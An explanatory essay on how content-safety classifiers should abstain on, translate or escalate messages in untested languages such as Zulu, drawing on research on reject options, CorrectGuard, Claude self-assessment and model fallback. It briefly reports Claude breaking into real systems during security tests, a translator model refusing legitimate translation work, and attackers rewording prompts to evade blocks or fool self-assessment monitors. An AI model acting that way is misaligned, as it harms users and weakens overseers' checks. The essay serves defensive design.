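When a classifier abstains, the system still has to do something with the message. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely at a reasonable cost, lists possible next steps, including asking the user for more information, calling a more capable model, requesting human review and blocking an irreversible action. It argues that the practical problem is matching the follow-up to the uncertainty. This requires the classifier to report why it abstained. Asking what the user meant can help when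 a message is ambiguous, but not when the classifier abstained because it hasn't been tested in Zulu, since the user's reply would probably be in Zulu too.

People other than the operator also bear the consequences. If someone posts a threat in a game, another player receives it. But the operator knows its users and its product better than the vendor does, and users can complain to the operator.

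### Two Google services

Google has built one service that returns an error for unsupported languages and another that returns a score with a label.

The first, Perspective API, scores online comments for toxicity. It is available in 18 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but not Zulu, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Under Google's March 2020 specification, the caller can name a comment's language or let the service detect it. If detection fails, or if any of the languages is unsupported, the service returns an error rather than a score that the developer could misread.

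Developers can bypass this check, and some probably do so by accident. When the caller specifies a language, the service chooses its model based on that language. A developer who labels every comment as English will presumably get an English model's score for a Zulu comment instead of an error.

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will end the service after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving elsewhere. Sites that relied on Perspective's error for unsupported languages will have to check how their next classifier handles them. Azure AI Content Safety, for example, will return an ordinary-looking score for a Zulu comment.

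The second service is Google's Natural Language API. *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for the API's moderation function, describes a response containing the scores, the language and a true-or-false field named "languageSupported". If the language is unsupported, the service may still return scores "on a best effort basis". The "languageSupported" field, which Azure's customers lack, lets a developer find untested messages with one line of code.

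Only Perspective's error is abstention in the strict sense. The Natural Language API returns its usual verdict with a warning. That verdict may still be useful, since a classifier can do well in a language its vendor doesn't support. But developers can overlook a warning field, whereas a program that doesn't handle Perspective's error will fail on the first Zulu comment. A service could combine the two by returning an error unless the caller has asked for best-effort scores. That would protect developers who have never thought about languages, and the others would only need to change one setting.

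Both designs depend on what "supported" means. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists support as "yes" for nine languages and "limited" for five others, including Hindi and Arabic. A true-or-false field can't express that middle category. A classifier can also be inaccurate in a language it supports. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective gave German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, across various translations. German is one of Perspective's 18 supported languages, so a developer would have received those scores without an error message.

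### Pricing the options

An operator whose classifier can abstain needs a rule for when it should. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The idea is to compare the expected costs and take the cheapest option. If *p* is the probability that a message is harmful, then:

- letting the message in costs *p* times the cost of a miss
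- blocking it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm
- abstaining costs a fixed amount, whatever *p* is

Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to abstaining, which might reflect a moderator's time. If *p* is the probability that a message is harmful, letting it in has the lowest expected loss when 1,000*p* is less than 0.5, or *p* is below 0.0005. Blocking it has the lowest expected loss when 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, or *p* is above 0.5. Between those values, the classifier should abstain.

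An operator who couldn't abstain would switch from allowing messages to blocking them at a *p* of about 0.001, where either choice has an expected loss of about 1. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than that.

These penalties are invented, but the earlier English and Zulu figures show how much the decision to abstain depends on them. An unflagged message had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful if it was in English, and about 2 per cent if it was in Zulu and the classifier understood no Zulu. The table compares three operators, all of which assign a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to an abstention.

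| Cost of a miss | Let in if *p* is below | Unflagged English message (*p* = 0.002) | Unflagged Zulu message (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | Let in | Let in |
| 100 | 0.005 | Let in | Abstain |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | Abstain | Abstain |

The recipe site may be in the top row, where misses do so little harm that the operator can ignore coverage. In the bottom row, even the tested English classifier isn't good enough, and every unflagged message needs another check. Coverage changes the decision only in the middle row. A vendor can't choose one action for Zulu messages that suits all three customers, which is the best argument for leaving the choice to the customers.

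Treating the cost of abstaining as fixed is a simplification, because whoever handles the message next can also make mistakes. Suppose the moderator misses one harmful message in 100. For the operator in the bottom row, abstaining then costs 0.5 + 10*p*, and blocking has the lowest expected cost above a *p* of about 0.045 instead of 0.5. About 27 per cent of the English messages that the classifier flagged were harmful, so this operator should block them rather than send them to the moderator. *RADE* calculates the expected cost of a request in a similar way, adding the costs of retries, human review and remaining failures, each multiplied by its probability. If nobody reads the held messages, abstaining has the same effect as blocking.

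In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) studied two alternatives that don't require the operator to say how bad an abstention is. The operator can set a maximum error rate and have the classifier answer as often as possible within it, or set a minimum answer rate and have the classifier make as few errors as possible. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost-based model, which is to answer where the expected loss is low and abstain where it is high. If misses and false alarms aren't equally bad, the operator still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed threat, which many will find hard.

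### Answer rate and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave the modern definitions of answer rate and selective risk in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Plotting one against the other shows what share of inputs a classifier must leave unanswered to reach a given accuracy.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts a classifier's verdicts on labelled examples from most to least confident. Suppose 150 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If the 400 most confident include 8 errors, the classifier can answer 40 per cent of the time with a selective risk of 2 per cent. If the top 700 include 35 errors, it can answer 70 per cent of the time with a risk of 5 per cent. Answering everything raises the risk to 15 per cent. An operator who wants an error rate of at most 2 per cent would therefore need the classifier to abstain on 600 of the 1,000 examples.

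Either number alone can mislead, as *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out. A vendor could report a very low error rate by having the classifier answer only the easy cases.

Selective risk can also mislead when harmful messages are rare. The English classifier from the first section made 51 errors in 1,000 messages, a risk of 5.1 per cent. A useless classifier that called every message safe would miss all 20 harmful messages but make no other errors, so its risk would be only 2 per cent. Weighting a miss at 1,000 and a false alarm at 1 corrects the ranking, giving weighted error totals of 2,049 for the English classifier and 20,000 for the useless one. Operators should therefore ask for recall and false-alarm rates among the answered messages as well as selective risk.

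El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a classifier could avoid all mistakes by abstaining. They assumed that a known set of candidate rules contains a perfect one. The classifier answers only when every candidate that fits the training examples gives the same answer. The perfect rule is one of those candidates, so a unanimous answer must be right. This guarantee would hold in Zulu as well as in English if the same perfect rule covered both, though unfamiliar inputs would lead to more abstentions. But they showed that for some common families of rules, the classifier could, in the worst case, abstain on everything. Nobody has a set of candidates known to contain a perfect rule for recognising threats, so real systems use confidence scores.

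### What makes a good ranking

In the example with 150 errors, a perfect ranking would put all the errors last, and the classifier could answer 85 per cent of inputs without a mistake. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) identifies five reasons real classifiers fall short of this: inherently ambiguous examples, a model too weak for the task, confidence scores that rank verdicts in the wrong order, too few test examples, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the inputs.

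Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores to match how often it is right. If verdicts with a score of 0.9 are right only 70 per cent of the time, a developer can relabel them as 0.7. But if the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the classifier still abstains on the same inputs at any given answer rate. In experiments on images, a common calibration method made the scores more accurate but hardly improved abstention. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the scores.

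When the researchers altered the images or used medical data from a different hospital system, the classifiers' rankings fell further short of perfect and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The main experiments used images and artificial data, with only a small test on language models, and counted every error equally, so they don't show how well a safety classifier would rank its verdicts when a miss matters 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

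The paper also describes how to detect a poor ranking by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence scores do, the ranking can be improved.

### CorrectGuard

Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) applied a second model of this kind to safety classifiers in *CorrectGuard*. They started from a privacy problem. Companies often promise that their staff won't read customers' messages, so nobody can label live traffic to find out how often the classifier is wrong. Their "correctness model" receives a message and the classifier's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right. It learns from public examples with known answers and needs no access to the classifier's internals.

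The researchers used 13 public datasets, with up to 6,000 examples from each. The datasets include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training), attack instructions hidden in other material, attempts to extract information, and harmless questions. They trained each correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on all 13. Each test therefore used a dataset the model had not been trained on, as might happen after a product launch.

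The classifiers were three open-weight models: Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. Averaged over the 13 sets, they were right 58, 68 and 69 per cent of the time. Their false-alarm rates were 6 to 10 per cent, but they missed 46 to 59 per cent of the harmful examples.

#### Predicting the errors

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, predicted errors best. For Granite Guardian, it correctly predicted whether the verdict was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for assuming that every verdict was right. It beat that assumption on 11 of the 13 sets. The gains were smaller for the stronger classifiers. For Qwen3Guard, the most accurate version gained 11 percentage points on average but helped on only 6 sets.

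GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers, which can't be ranked, so for abstention Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models that produce a probability. Some were language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for the task. Others were small networks that worked from embeddings, as LionGuard 2 does.

They summarised each ranking by the area under its risk curve, which is the average selective risk over all possible answer rates, so lower is better. Without any ranking, the area equals the classifier's overall error rate, which was between 0.33 and 0.44 on the pooled examples. The best rankings reduced it to between 0.17 and 0.22. A perfect ranking of the same verdicts would reach about 0.06 to 0.12, so CorrectGuard was a large improvement but still left many errors among the trusted verdicts.

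At an error rate of at most 10 per cent, an operator could keep between 23.8 and 36.1 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the classifier. At 15 per cent, the range was 37.5 to 52.0 per cent. Even with the best classifier, an operator who set the 10 per cent limit would need another way to handle 64 per cent of the messages. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks than these datasets, so the share of verdicts an operator could keep might be quite different in a live product.

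#### Usable rankings, unreliable probabilities

The correctness models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Even for the best pairing of correctness model and classifier, the predicted probability differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 21 percentage points on average. The models were much better at ranking verdicts. In all 15 pairings, the highest-scoring fifth of verdicts was right more often than the lowest-scoring fifth, in one case by about 37 percentage points.

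Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank verdicts, not to estimate accuracy. But Chow's rule compares *p* with fixed thresholds, and an operator can't use a probability that is off by 20 points to tell whether *p* is above or below 0.0005.

An operator can't tell from the ranking alone where to stop trusting the verdicts. The researchers could find the point where errors reached 10 per cent because they had the correct answers for the test sets. An operator with unlabelled Zulu messages could sort them by score but wouldn't know whether 10 or 40 per cent of the verdicts in the top quarter were wrong.

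The ranking may also not work in Zulu at all. The 13 datasets differ mainly in the type of attack and content, and the researchers didn't hold out any languages. A correctness model that has seen only English examples would itself be out of coverage on a Zulu message. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the text with a noisy fingerprint that keeps only part of its meaning, to protect privacy further. At 10 per cent risk, the operator could then keep only 14.4 per cent of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2 per cent of the other two classifiers'. A correctness model that extracts little meaning from Zulu text might do no better.

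### When the probability is wrong

The main weakness of abstaining is that it requires a trustworthy estimate of *p*, which operators are least likely to have for inputs outside coverage. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which for a safety classifier would mean one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Choosing those thresholds well would still require labelled examples.

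Chow's paper shows that, if a classifier's probabilities are right, its error rate can be calculated from how often it abstains at each threshold, without counting errors directly. This would be useful for untested languages, but a classifier that is confidently wrong in Zulu will seldom abstain, and the calculation will give a low error rate.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a small language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from other sources, such as news articles and trivia. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80 per cent of the time on familiar questions but only 45 per cent on unfamiliar ones. With one confidence threshold for both, it abstained too rarely on the unfamiliar questions.

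The researchers then trained a simple second model to predict when the answers were wrong, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. With a target of 80 per cent accuracy, the system could answer 48 per cent of the questions using the original confidence scores. Training the second model only on familiar questions raised this to 54 per cent, and adding questions from one unfamiliar source raised it to 56 per cent, even though the test used a different unfamiliar source. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75 per cent.

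The gains were larger when the two unfamiliar sources resembled each other. If the same is true of languages, labelled examples in Xhosa, a close relative of Zulu, should help more with Zulu than examples in French would. This needs testing, because the experiment varied the source of the questions and not their language, and today's models are far more capable than the ones it tested.

Newer methods offer formal guarantees. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one that measures the error rate at different thresholds on a labelled calibration set, adds a margin for chance, and picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions within the target error rate. The guarantee doesn't extend to Zulu messages if the calibration set is in English, and even with a suitable set it doesn't hold against someone who picks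 inputs to defeat the classifier. An operator with enough labelled Zulu messages for a calibration set could instead use them to measure the classifier's error rates and bring Zulu inside coverage.

#### Abstaining on a whole language

Operators can avoid relying on the classifier's confidence by abstaining on every message in an untested language. This takes a language detector, or a field like Google's, and a rough estimate of the harm rate. For the operator whose misses cost 1,000, abstaining is the cheapest option at any harm rate between 0.05 and 50 per cent, so a guess of 2 per cent could be 20 times too high or too low without changing the decision. If the moderator misses one harmful message in 100, the upper limit drops to about 4.5 per cent, and the operator has to estimate the rate more carefully.

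Kamath and colleagues considered a similar policy, abstaining on everything that looks unfamiliar, and rejected it as too conservative because their model answered 40 to 50 per cent of questions correctly for most unfamiliar sources. That objection is weaker for safety classifiers, because being right half the time on a yes-or-no verdict is no better than guessing at random. But the policy still discards good verdicts in languages that the classifier handles well, and it makes all speakers of an untested language wait.

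Abstaining can be temporary. If a Zulu-speaking moderator reads every held message and records a decision, the operator builds a labelled sample of its own traffic. The operator could also run the classifier on these messages without acting on its verdicts, estimate its recall and false-alarm rate in Zulu, and then decide whether to start using it.

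## The case for escalating

When a classifier can't judge a message in Zulu, a translator can put it into English, a larger model may already be able to process Zulu, and a Zulu speaker can read it. If escalating works, a cook who asks about pumpkin gets a recipe a little late instead of a refusal, and a threat in Zulu gets the same scrutiny as one in English.

Escalating requires extra computing, time or wages, and it only helps if the new reader is better at Zulu than the classifier. Operators can easily misjudge this, because a translator or a larger model may be as untested in Zulu as the classifier.

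### Decoding and Unicode normalisation

Encodings are the easiest case. A program can turn "SGFwcHkgYmlydGhkYXk=" back into "Happy birthday" almost instantly, and the classifier then scores ordinary English. But people can encode a message twice, so the program should keep decoding until it reaches plain text or a set limit. A TIFF file can also hold several pages, and a converter that turns only the first into a PNG leaves the rest unchecked.

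Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several characters for what looks like one letter. Unicode normalisation replaces many of them with a standard form. It can turn the wide letters that Japanese keyboards produce, as in "ｐｕｍｐｋｉｎ", into "pumpkin". It doesn't replace the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", though most readers can't tell them apart. The version that handles wide letters also turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. That hardly matters for detecting threats, but a maths tutor given the normalised text would give the wrong answer.

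### Rewriting network traffic

Network security has a form of conversion meant to address the mismatch between detector and target described earlier. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that sits in the path of traffic entering a site and rewrites anything ambiguous before the detector or the target receives it.

In one example, an attacker sends two versions of a four-letter word, one spelling "nice" and the other "root". Some computers keep the first copy of each letter and others keep the second, so the detector can't predict which word the target will read. The normaliser overwrites each later copy with the earlier one, so the detector and the target both receive the same nonsense word, "noct".

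A chatbot operator who translates Zulu only for the classifier doesn't get this benefit, because the chatbot still reads the original Zulu, which may differ from the English the classifier checked. To normalise fully, the operator would give the chatbot the English as well and translate its answer back into Zulu. If the translator then garbled a harmful request into a harmless one, the chatbot would answer the harmless one.

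Full normalisation also breaks some honest uses. A chatbot that receives only an English version of a Zulu poem can't help someone with its rhythm. Handley and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with network traffic. Each data packet carries a limit on how many network hops it can make. Raising low limits removes one ambiguity but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on them. The researchers found more than 70 possible normalisations and argued that each site should weigh such trade-offs for itself.

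They also describe an alternative, analysing every possible reading separately. A system could score "Pumpkins" both as a word and as the data it would represent in Base64, and act on the more worrying result. This works when there are only a few readings. But the "nice" and "root" example has two options for each of four letters, which makes 16 readings, and a message with 20 such ambiguities would have more than a million.

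### Translating before classifying

Translation between human languages is inexact, so operators need to know how well a classifier does on translated text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, provides some of the best measurements. It used toxic and harmless text in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people, to compare translating the text for an English classifier with giving the original to a classifier that supports the language. Each method's score was the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic message above a randomly chosen harmless one.

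When no available classifier had trained on the same kind of data, the best translation method beat the best direct method in 13 of 16 languages. When a classifier had trained on such data, translation still won in three of seven languages. The researchers chose the best combination of translator and classifier after seeing the results, which an operator without labelled examples can't do. But when they used one fixed multilingual classifier for the direct method, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

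Translation helped more in languages with a lot of online text, the ones an operator is most likely to have tested already. The web collection that the researchers used to compare languages had about 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic. They didn't test Zulu. The translators included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far behind today's models, so current results may be better. The classifiers' task was also to detect toxic and hateful language, which differs from recognising a request for help with fraud.

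Some translations failed because the translator, Llama 3.1 8B, is a general-purpose model with safety training and sometimes refused to translate toxic text. If the system passes "I can't help with that" to the classifier in place of a threat, the classifier will probably rate it harmless. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model never refused in a hand-checked sample covering five languages. The extra training improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with more online text, but it could make detection worse in the others. An operator can also add a check for refusals and send the affected messages to a person.

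Translating messages into English before classifying them helps only if enough of the harmful content survives translation. Suppose, as before, that the classifier catches 50 per cent of harmful Zulu messages directly and 90 per cent of harmful English ones. If the harm survives translation in 80 per cent of cases, and the classifier handles translated English as well as any other English, translating first raises recall to 72 per cent. If the harm survives in fewer than about 56 per cent of cases, translating first lowers recall. Without labelled Zulu messages, the operator can't tell whether translation helps, so adding a translator doesn't bring Zulu inside validated coverage.

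### What translation loses

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes translating inputs into English first as a competitive approach, because English classifiers are relatively mature. It also warns that translation can introduce errors and shift meaning, especially in dialects, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms. Zulu is one such language because it builds long words out of many parts.

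Translation can remove toxicity or add it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation systems for 1,600 languages, concentrates on added toxicity because translation users consider it the worse fault. When text is translated before it reaches a safety classifier, added toxicity causes false alarms and removed toxicity causes misses. An operator who worries more about misses therefore shouldn't rely on a translator's reputation with ordinary users.

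Implied threats are especially easy to lose in translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) identifies context-dependent toxicity as one of the main remaining difficulties. An accurate translation can also mislead the classifier. The Singlish complaint "jump down MRT track" would become something like "jump onto the metro tracks", which an English classifier could reasonably flag even though the speaker is only frustrated.

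*CultureGuard* (2025) suggests a way to catch translations that change a safety label. It translated English examples into other languages to train a classifier, translated them back, and used an English guard model to compare the labels of the two English versions. This works because the original examples are in English. A live Zulu message has no English original. The operator would have to translate it into English and back, then compare the two Zulu texts, which requires something that can judge Zulu.

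Translating the training data in advance avoids delaying users and lets the classifier read their original words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way. Its developers gave the translator instructions for each language on script, formality and borrowed words, and asked for text that sounded like a native speaker's. In the languages with the least text, they held back up to 70 per cent of the examples from training to measure how well the classifier's skill carried over. However, they didn't translate the jailbreak-style framings, which they had written for English, so the translated examples cover plain harmful requests better than disguised ones.

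### A stronger checker

A stronger checker may be able to read the original message without a translator. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that recognising misuse is a capability, so more powerful models should be better at it. A large model trained on plenty of Zulu might detect a threat that a small classifier misses.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found some evidence for this when they translated the instructions given to AI agents. Every statistically significant drop in recall came from a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B, the guard that did worse in Amharic, also lost 4.5 points in French and 3.1 in German, so small guards can struggle even in languages with a lot of online text. Translation mainly made some other guards block harmless steps that they had allowed in English. A larger guard may therefore catch more threats but still block harmless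 steps for Zulu speakers.

Large classifiers cost more to run, so companies look for ways to use them sparingly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic combined larger classifiers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The system used a fortieth as much computing as the company's baseline and refused 0.05 per cent of live traffic.

A common way to save money is to have a cheap classifier check every message and send only the suspicious ones to a stronger, more expensive one. This fails for an untested language such as Zulu if the cheap classifier can't recognise a Zulu threat as suspicious. The operator has to escalate every Zulu message instead, whatever its score. If 1 per cent of messages are in untested languages and the stronger classifier costs 50 times as much per message, this raises the cost of classification by about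 half.

Anthropic initially missed an incident because the first stage of its search left out relevant transcripts. It was looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but it omitted some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and a fourth incident was later found among those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A simple scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

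#### Self-assessment

The model that has just answered a message is an obvious candidate for a stronger checker, since it must have understood the message well enough to reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude this way. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

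The method needs little extra computing because it reuses results the system already has in memory from processing the conversation. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, it adds less than 2 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude, while some separate checkers use almost a quarter of a system's computing.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count any harm that both missed. They also aren't broken down by language, so they can't show whether Claude assesses Zulu as well as English.

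Two other results offer indirect evidence. 凤凰网 reports that recall rose from about 16 per cent in the smallest of four models to 96 per cent in the largest, which fits the argument that stronger models make better checkers. When Anthropic removed examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still caught those kinds of misuse almost as often, which suggests that it can recognise harmful subjects it hasn't trained on. A Zulu request for help with fraud is a different problem, because the language may be unfamiliar even though the subject is not. Claude also learned to write its assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it could inherit any mistakes that model makes about Zulu.

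Handley and colleagues considered a similar idea for networks, running a detector on every protected computer. Each detector would have access to its own computer's interpretation of the traffic, which would remove the ambiguity. They set the idea aside because a site would lose the advantage of monitoring all its traffic cheaply from a few places. This objection is weaker for self-assessment, which adds little computing.

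A bigger concern is that a model's assessment of its own answers isn't independent. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that persuades a model to help with something harmful may also persuade it to report that nothing was wrong. O’Shei expects companies to keep separate checks alongside self-assessment. The same concern applies to honest mistakes, since a model that misreads a Zulu idiom when answering will probably misread it again when assessing its answer.

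Self-assessment is also a poor way to stop individual messages. When Anthropic tested it as a real-time block, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 per cent, according to 凤凰网. Attackers could see which messages triggered the block and reword them. Anthropic therefore uses it after Claude has answered, and groups the flags by organisation each night so that staff can investigate accounts with several serious ones. One search found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. An operator could find persistent misuse in Zulu this way if Claude reads Zulu well, but only after the first harmful answers had been sent.

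### A less capable answering model

An operator can also limit the harm an answer could do, without judging the message more accurately. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5 by sending some requests to a less capable Opus model.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how this worked at launch. Classifiers checked for requests about offensive cybersecurity or biology, and for attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. When a classifier blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. If Fable had already started writing, the partial answer stayed and Opus continued it. Opus could then handle the rest of the conversation.

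Developers who build products on Claude must ask for this fallback in every request. If they don't, or if Opus is too busy, they receive a refusal. The response records which model answered. Anthropic doesn't charge for the input if a classifier blocks a request before Fable writes anything, and it charges for the Opus input at 10 per cent of the normal price. For most users, the main drawback is therefore a weaker answer.

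Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that at launch the company used a broad filter that blocked almost all biology questions from reaching Fable, knowing that this would frustrate honest users. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

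In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. By then the fallback was a newer model, Opus 5. People asking about symptoms or lab results now get Fable's answer far more often, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

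These classifiers respond to a message's subject or purpose, and Anthropic doesn't describe them as responding to unfamiliar languages or formats. The question about pumpkin wouldn't go to Opus for being in Zulu, and a Zulu question about a pathogen would go there only if the classifier recognised the subject. The fallback is therefore one way an operator could handle out-of-coverage inputs, but Anthropic's results don't show how well it would work on those inputs.

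An operator could adapt this approach by sending every message in an untested language to the weaker model. If the science chatbot received one dangerous request among 10,000 Zulu messages, the 9,999 people with harmless questions would get an answer instead of a refusal, and the person making the dangerous request would get less dangerous help than the stronger model could give. The operator could go back to using the stronger model for each language after testing the classifier in it, much as Anthropic started with a broad filter and narrowed it.

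Falling back to a weaker model works only if the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. A weaker model can still write a convincing threat or a fraudulent email. It may also write worse Zulu, and Zulu speakers would keep getting weaker answers until somebody tested the classifier in Zulu. A fallback doesn't help when the classifier screens comments on a news site, because no model is answering.

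### People

A Zulu speaker can recognise an implied threat or a figure of speech in a Zulu message. People still make mistakes, though, and a Zulu speaker may not know which questions about a virus are dangerous. Some messages will need a virologist as well as a Zulu speaker.

The larger problem is the number of messages. If a service sends 10,000 cases a day to reviewers and each takes two minutes, the work takes about 333 hours a day. Covering that seven days a week would require about 59 people, each working five eight-hour days, before allowing for breaks or holidays. At the same pace, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would have taken about 307,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work for one person.

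The company also has to find reviewers who read each language. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 cases are in Zulu. One person could read them in less than seven hours a day. But if users expect an answer at any hour, somebody has to be available for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. They would spend most of their time waiting. With 50 languages, a company would probably share reviewers with other firms or accept long delays in the rarer languages.

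A stronger checker can reduce reviewers' workload. If it settles 95 per cent of the 10,000 cases, people read only 500, which takes about 17 hours, or just over two shifts. Reviewers would otherwise never see the harmful messages that the checker wrongly cleared, so they should also read a random sample of its decisions. Companies with the kind of privacy promise that led to CorrectGuard can't send messages to reviewers at all.

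Users need something while they wait for a review. Someone cooking dinner won't wait until morning for advice about pumpkin. A chatbot could immediately give an answer from a less capable model and offer a better one after the review. A bank can leave the money where it is and tell the customer when to expect a decision. A news site can hide a comment until somebody has read it, though the discussion may be over by then.

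The operator also has to decide what happens when more messages arrive than people can read, whether on a busy day or because someone is flooding the queue. Handley and colleagues' normaliser had a similar problem when it ran short of memory. Because traffic had to pass through it, it could shut down connections that seemed to be making no progress and keep the others going, whereas a detector that only watched the traffic had to let everything through. Reviewers can likewise hold messages back only if delivery waits for their decision. If they review messages after delivery, a backlog means players will read a Zulu threat in a game before any reviewer does.

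## How much accuracy is lost outside validated coverage

People who favour different responses to out-of-coverage inputs disagree about four things: how much accuracy a classifier loses on them, whether a system can recognise them, what changes when someone picks them on purpose, and what downsides each response has and for whom. The case for passing them through depends most on the loss of accuracy. Suppose 20 in every thousand messages are harmful, and a classifier catches 18 of them in English and 17 in Zulu. An operator who passes Zulu through lets in one extra harmful message per thousand, which many would accept. If the classifier catches only 2 in Zulu, the operator lets in 16 extra and can't tell from the scores.

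Researchers have found classifiers close to both extremes.

### Small losses

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to build a classifier for 100 languages with labelled examples in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in all 100. They translated one set of prompts into every language, averaged the numbers XLM-R produced for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages, which gave eight groups. They then trained the classifier on machine-translated examples in one or two widely used languages from each group.

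The test covered 11 languages for which the classifier had no labelled training examples, including Hausa, Javanese and Icelandic. The larger version had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the other languages. The smaller version scored 83.7 in English and between 77.7 and 85.7 in the others. Training on labelled examples in the target language improved scores only slightly. For Sindhi, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1, slightly more than one trained on Sindhi.

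The averages probably understate the loss. Some of the six test sets, such as StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score perfectly on them. On Aegis 2.0, which also has harmless examples, the larger version fell from 85 in English to 78 in Hausa and Icelandic. All 11 languages were in XLM-R's pretraining data, so the results don't measure the loss in languages nearly absent from that data.

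The strongest general models may lose even less accuracy. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated users' instructions to AI agents, the error rates of the three frontier models they tested changed by at most about one percentage point. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed an average of 1.5 per cent of verdicts, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4 per cent, after subtracting the changes caused by a trivial spacing edit. Everything except the instruction stayed in English, so these figures are probably low for a classifier that has to judge a whole message in Amharic.

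### Large losses

Some classifiers lose far more accuracy than others on multilingual prompts. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) tested 11 classifiers on a set of English prompts and on PolyGuardPrompts, which is largely a translation of that set into 17 languages. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard scored 91 on both sets, and PolyGuard-Qwen, trained on the same 17 languages, scored 90 in English and 91 on the multilingual set. WildGuard fell from 90 to 81. Opir-edge, a very small classifier built for speed, fell from 90 to 52. A multilingual version of Opir-edge, trained on 23 languages, still fell from 95 to 59.

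An operator who had only the English scores would have thought WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Opir-edge about equally good.

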